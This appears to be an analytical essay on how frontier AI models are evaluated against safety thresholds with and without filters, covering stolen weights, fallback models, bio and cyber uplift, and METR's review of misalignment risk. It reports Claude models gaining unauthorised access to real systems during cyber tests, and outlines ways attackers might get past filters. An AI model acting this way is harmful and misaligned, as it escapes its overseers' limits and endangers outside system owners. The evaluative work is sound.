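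A thief can run stolen weights without any filters and can train the model further until it stops refusing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers both stolen and modified weights for this reason. A refusal during testing is therefore little evidence that the model would be safe if stolen, and a helpful-only model is the closest match to what the thief would have.

Developers also use models that customers never get. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post about Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, notes that on 15 July the company's most capable model was Model 2, an internal model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. An outsider couldn't have tested Model 2 through a production API. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risk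 from misaligned agents inside AI companies.

Safety testing is itself a use of the unfiltered model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cyber evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They ran without the cyber safeguards of the released models, as is standard in such tests. Estimating the danger to the owners of those systems therefore required knowing what the unfiltered models could do.

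For vetted users, the unsafeguarded model gives a cautious estimate, and testing with the partner's own exemptions gives a closer one.

With an open release, the developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but users don't have to run it. The developer can't take the weights back if someone finds a way to remove the refusals. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and cyber tasks, and judged that even these fell short of its "High" capability threshold. Testing versions trained this way is a much better test for an open release than asking the ordinary model dangerous questions and counting the refusals.

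### Misuse by the public and usefulness to customers

The public uses the model through the filters, so the evaluator needs to know both how much harm the model could help with and how hard the safeguards are to get past. A weak filter doesn't matter much if the model has no dangerous ability, but even a filter that rarely fails could be a problem if the model has a great deal of it.

The deployed system can also include a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. Anthropic tested how often its models responded harmlessly to harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Mythos 5 did so 97.09% of the time and Fable 5, with its filters on, 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. In the Claude.ai app, which has its own system prompt, Fable 5 reached 98.51%. In these policy areas, the app's system prompt apparently did more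 than the filters to prevent harmful responses.

Fable 5 also refused few harmless prompts, 0.01% through the API and 0.49% in the app. Both rates are far below the 36% of textbook questions that its filters blocked in the MMLU test. But Anthropic drew its prompts from its policy areas and tested Fable 5 with model switching on, so an answer from Opus 4.8 probably didn't count as a refusal. A biology student who used the API without a fallback would have been refused much more often than 0.01% of the time.

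### Thresholds before and after protections

A safety framework can compare a capability threshold with what the model could do without safeguards, or with what people can get from it once the safeguards are on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly make the first comparison, and xAI makes the second for its numerical limits.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's early policies committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Under the 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold once the required safeguards were ready, but the model still counted as having passed it.

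In February 2026, Anthropic separated the protections it plans to provide by itself from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to alone. Its thresholds still describe what AI systems can do, but every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report that assesses the risk remaining after its protections. The current policy therefore includes one judgement made before accounting for protections and another made after.

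Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems is a partial exception. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that has some capacity for independent action and deception. The same model could meet this description when used inside a major AI company but fall well short of it when used in a customer's spreadsheet.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds. Under the April 2025 version, the company estimates the full capability that an attacker could extract, if necessary by using a version of the model that rarely refuses. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at Critical also needs them during development. The December 2023 version instead allowed OpenAI to deploy only models whose risk score after mitigation was "medium" or lower. A good filter could lower that score,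 but under the 2025 version it only helps show that OpenAI can release a model safely despite its capability.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. The company runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. If a model reaches a misuse-related level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the protections are good enough, before general release.

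xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 takes a different approach to weapons and other misuse. Its main criterion for deployment is that the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Refusal training and filters both lower this rate, so a very capable model can meet the limit if its safeguards block enough questions.

| Framework | Threshold applies | Role of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
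| Anthropic, July 2026 | Before protections, except that the misalignment threshold also depends on use | Reduce the remaining risk, which Anthropic assesses separately |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before protections | Must be adequate before deployment at High, and during development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Before protections | Part of the safety case for release |
| xAI, August 2025 | After protections, for its limit on restricted queries | Help the system meet the limit |

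xAI's rule has the advantage of measuring something that members of the public will actually encounter. But a rate of 1 in 20 is less strict than it sounds if people can rephrase a question. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, 14 attempts would give a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a system may answer some questions every time and others never. The limit also can't tell xAI how carefully it needs to guard the weights, because a thief could ask the same questions without the filters.

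### Biology: the model first, then the filters

Anthropic began its biology argument for Fable 5 with the underlying model, which it tested in the Mythos 5 and helpful-only versions described earlier. It compared the results with two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the second if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon.

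In automated tests, the model scored 0.56 on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long tasks about acquiring pathogens, and Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. It was less reliable at designing DNA fragments that get past DNA sellers' checks, succeeding against at least one screening method for only 2 of 10 pathogens.

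Anthropic treated the model as having passed the first threshold and concluded that it fell just short of the second, which was harder to judge. In the crop exercise, two-person teams wrote plans with Mythos 5 in 16 hours. Expert graders estimated that these plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans after detecting the flaws in them.

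Anthropic then used the filters to restrict Fable 5's access to frontier biology and assessed the risk that remained. It judged the catastrophic risk from novel weapons to be low, though higher than for any of its earlier models.

The order matters because the same test run through Fable 5 could have led to a very different conclusion. In June, a harness that counted blocks as failures would have reported a virology score near zero, far below the experts' scores. With the fallback on, the score would have been close to the 0.47 that Opus 4.8 gets by itself.

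A score near zero would have been especially misleading here. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies. They consider low benchmark scores a good sign that a model adds little risk, but find high scores ambiguous because the tests leave out obstacles such as hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment. Filters lower scores, and low scores are the results evaluators have most reason to trust.

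The judgement is still hard when it starts from the model. Anthropic couldn't check in a laboratory whether the designs from its tests would work. It later decided that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that this decision depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human effort. Another evaluator can't easily repeat such tests, even with an unfiltered account.

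### Cybersecurity: the claim of no uplift

In cybersecurity, Anthropic also judged the underlying model. It placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two risk tiers, which covers models that give meaningful help with known attack techniques but still need people to complete large operations. It also claimed that Fable 5 gives no more help on cyber tasks than Opus 4.8.

The argument is that an attacker gains nothing by using Fable 5, because the filters fired consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests and routed the work to Opus 4.8.

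This is reasonable for people who make requests like those in the tests. The filters flagged nearly every ExploitBench attempt, but the requests in that benchmark are openly for a working exploit. An attacker might present the work as debugging, divide it among several accounts, or do the easy parts elsewhere and use Fable 5 only for the hardest step. The block rate on undisguised requests is very weak evidence of how often these approaches would work.

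A simple model shows how much can depend on the missing number. Let g be the share of attempts that get past the filters completely, and suppose Opus 4.8 handles all the others from the start. Then:

success rate = g × unfiltered model's rate + (1 − g) × Opus 4.8's rate

In one of its cyber tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 produced a working exploit for the Firefox browser in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. In another, CyberGym, the model has to reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, and the success rates were 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 78.1% for Opus 4.8.

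| Attempts that get past the filters (g) | Success rate, Firefox exploits | Success rate, CyberGym |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 78.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 78.2% |
| 10% | 16.8% | 78.7% |
| 50% | 48.6% | 81.0% |

On CyberGym, the claim of no uplift would be nearly true even if the filters failed half the time, because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are almost equally good. On the Firefox test, an attacker who got past Fable 5's filters on 11% of attempts would succeed twice as often as with Opus 4.8. Whether Fable 5 gives uplift therefore depends on how well its filters resist deliberate evasion, especially on tasks where it is furthest ahead.

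Running thousands more undisguised items would give a very precise block rate for undisguised requests but leave g unknown. The blocks are still useful evidence, since the claim would have failed if the filters had missed plain requests for exploits. Separately, Anthropic and outside testers tried to get past the cyber safeguards, with mixed results.

Testing the claim requires a comparison between attackers. An evaluator could give one team Fable 5 and an equally skilled team Opus 4.8, allow both the same amount of time, and count the tasks each team completes. The set should include tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 usually can't. If Opus 4.8 could also do every task in the set, the two teams might complete the same number even if the filters had failed.

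Anthropic made roughly this kind of comparison when it responded to the Amazon researchers that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. That comparison is much better evidence about uplift than a count of blocks, but it covers only one technique and a few pieces of software.

The "no uplift" claim is also relative to the fallback model. If Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with a stronger fallback, it could make the same claim about Fable 5 even though the system would give attackers more help than before. Anthropic's judgement about the underlying model doesn't depend on the fallback, and it would still hold if someone found a reliable way around the filters.

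### Whether safety belongs to the model or the system

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that you can't determine whether an AI model is safe by looking at the model alone. They think a model nobody can misuse is about as realistic as a computer nobody can misuse. One of their examples is phishing. A model that writes a persuasive email may have no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a criminal, because the harmful part is often a link or attachment added later. Email providers and web browsers can check the links, so they are in a better position to stop the attack.

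Their idea of a system includes the user, the target and everyone else's defences, as well as the model and its provider's filters. This wider idea fits some of the evidence in biology. Ho and Berg describe obstacles outside the model, such as the need for a well-equipped laboratory, so a high score on a virology test can't show by itself that an amateur could make a weapon.

Capability also depends on who is using the model and with what tools. In Anthropic's chemical weapons tests, people with more expertise got more help from the model, and its biology testers generally had web search and research tools. A "model-level" result is therefore a result for the model as used by a certain kind of user. Evaluators account for this by testing with the most expertise and the best tools they think an attacker could have.

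The case for model-level thresholds is that a provider's protections can disappear while the model's ability remains. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's biology filters hadn't run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. An assessment that assumed every outside user faced the filters would have been wrong for those eleven months. This reported failure seems to me a stronger argument than any hypothetical one.

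Providers also change their filters on purpose. After Anthropic updated its biology filters in August, a June test of the deployed system no longer described what customers could get. The June results for Mythos 5 were still informative about the model's biology ability, because the update only changed how much of that ability the public could use.

Attackers with enough resources may avoid the filters by stealing the weights. In explaining its biology filters, Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A company has to decide how well to protect a model's weights while it is still training the model, often before the filters for its release exist. It can base that decision only on what the model can do or soon will be able to do.

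Thresholds can change too. Anthropic (2026) reworded its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May, two weeks before it released Fable 5, to more closely match the threat it was worried about. Readers comparing threshold judgements across models therefore need to check that the company applied the same definition each time.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well against treating a model's refusals as proof of safety, or a high test score as proof of danger. It is less helpful for deciding when a company needs stronger protections, because the company can't wait to see how people use a model whose weights might already be worth stealing. A capability threshold is a sensible trigger for that decision. The company then needs to test the deployed system to find out whether the protections work, because measuring the model's ability can't show that.

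### METR's review of the misalignment finding

Customer-facing filters screen mainly for harmful requests. They offer much less protection against a model that acts against its developer's wishes during ordinary work, for example by tampering with a safety test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of a catastrophe from such behaviour is low. It claims, among other things, that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's controls would probably prevent many of the worst outcomes.

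Anthropic had previously called this risk very low. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cyber evaluations.

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

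The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

If a low risk rating rests mainly on limited capability, it is only as reliable as the capability tests, which can miss ability that a little more effort from testers would reveal. On two tests related to evading safeguards, Mythos 5 scored below the older Mythos Preview, but it came close to Mythos Preview's performance after Anthropic optimised its prompts or trained it on successful attempts.

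METR (2026) had a similar difficulty when it tested Mythos 5 before release. It ran the model through an API on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but didn't have enough hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on background trends and information from Anthropic.

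In November, after a separate assessment with much more access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

When customers use Fable 5, either Mythos 5 or Opus 4.8 may be acting at a given moment, so Anthropic treats the product's behaviour as a mixture of the two models'. An evaluator studying the risk from customers' use should test the deployed system as well as each model. For the risk from agents inside Anthropic, the behaviour and ability of the internal model matter most.

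Anthropic's policy allows a safety case to rely heavily on limited capability while the risk from misalignment is merely plausible. As models improve, that argument will weaken, and Anthropic will need better evidence that its internal monitoring and alignment training work. A stricter biology or cyber filter on the public API wouldn't provide that evidence.
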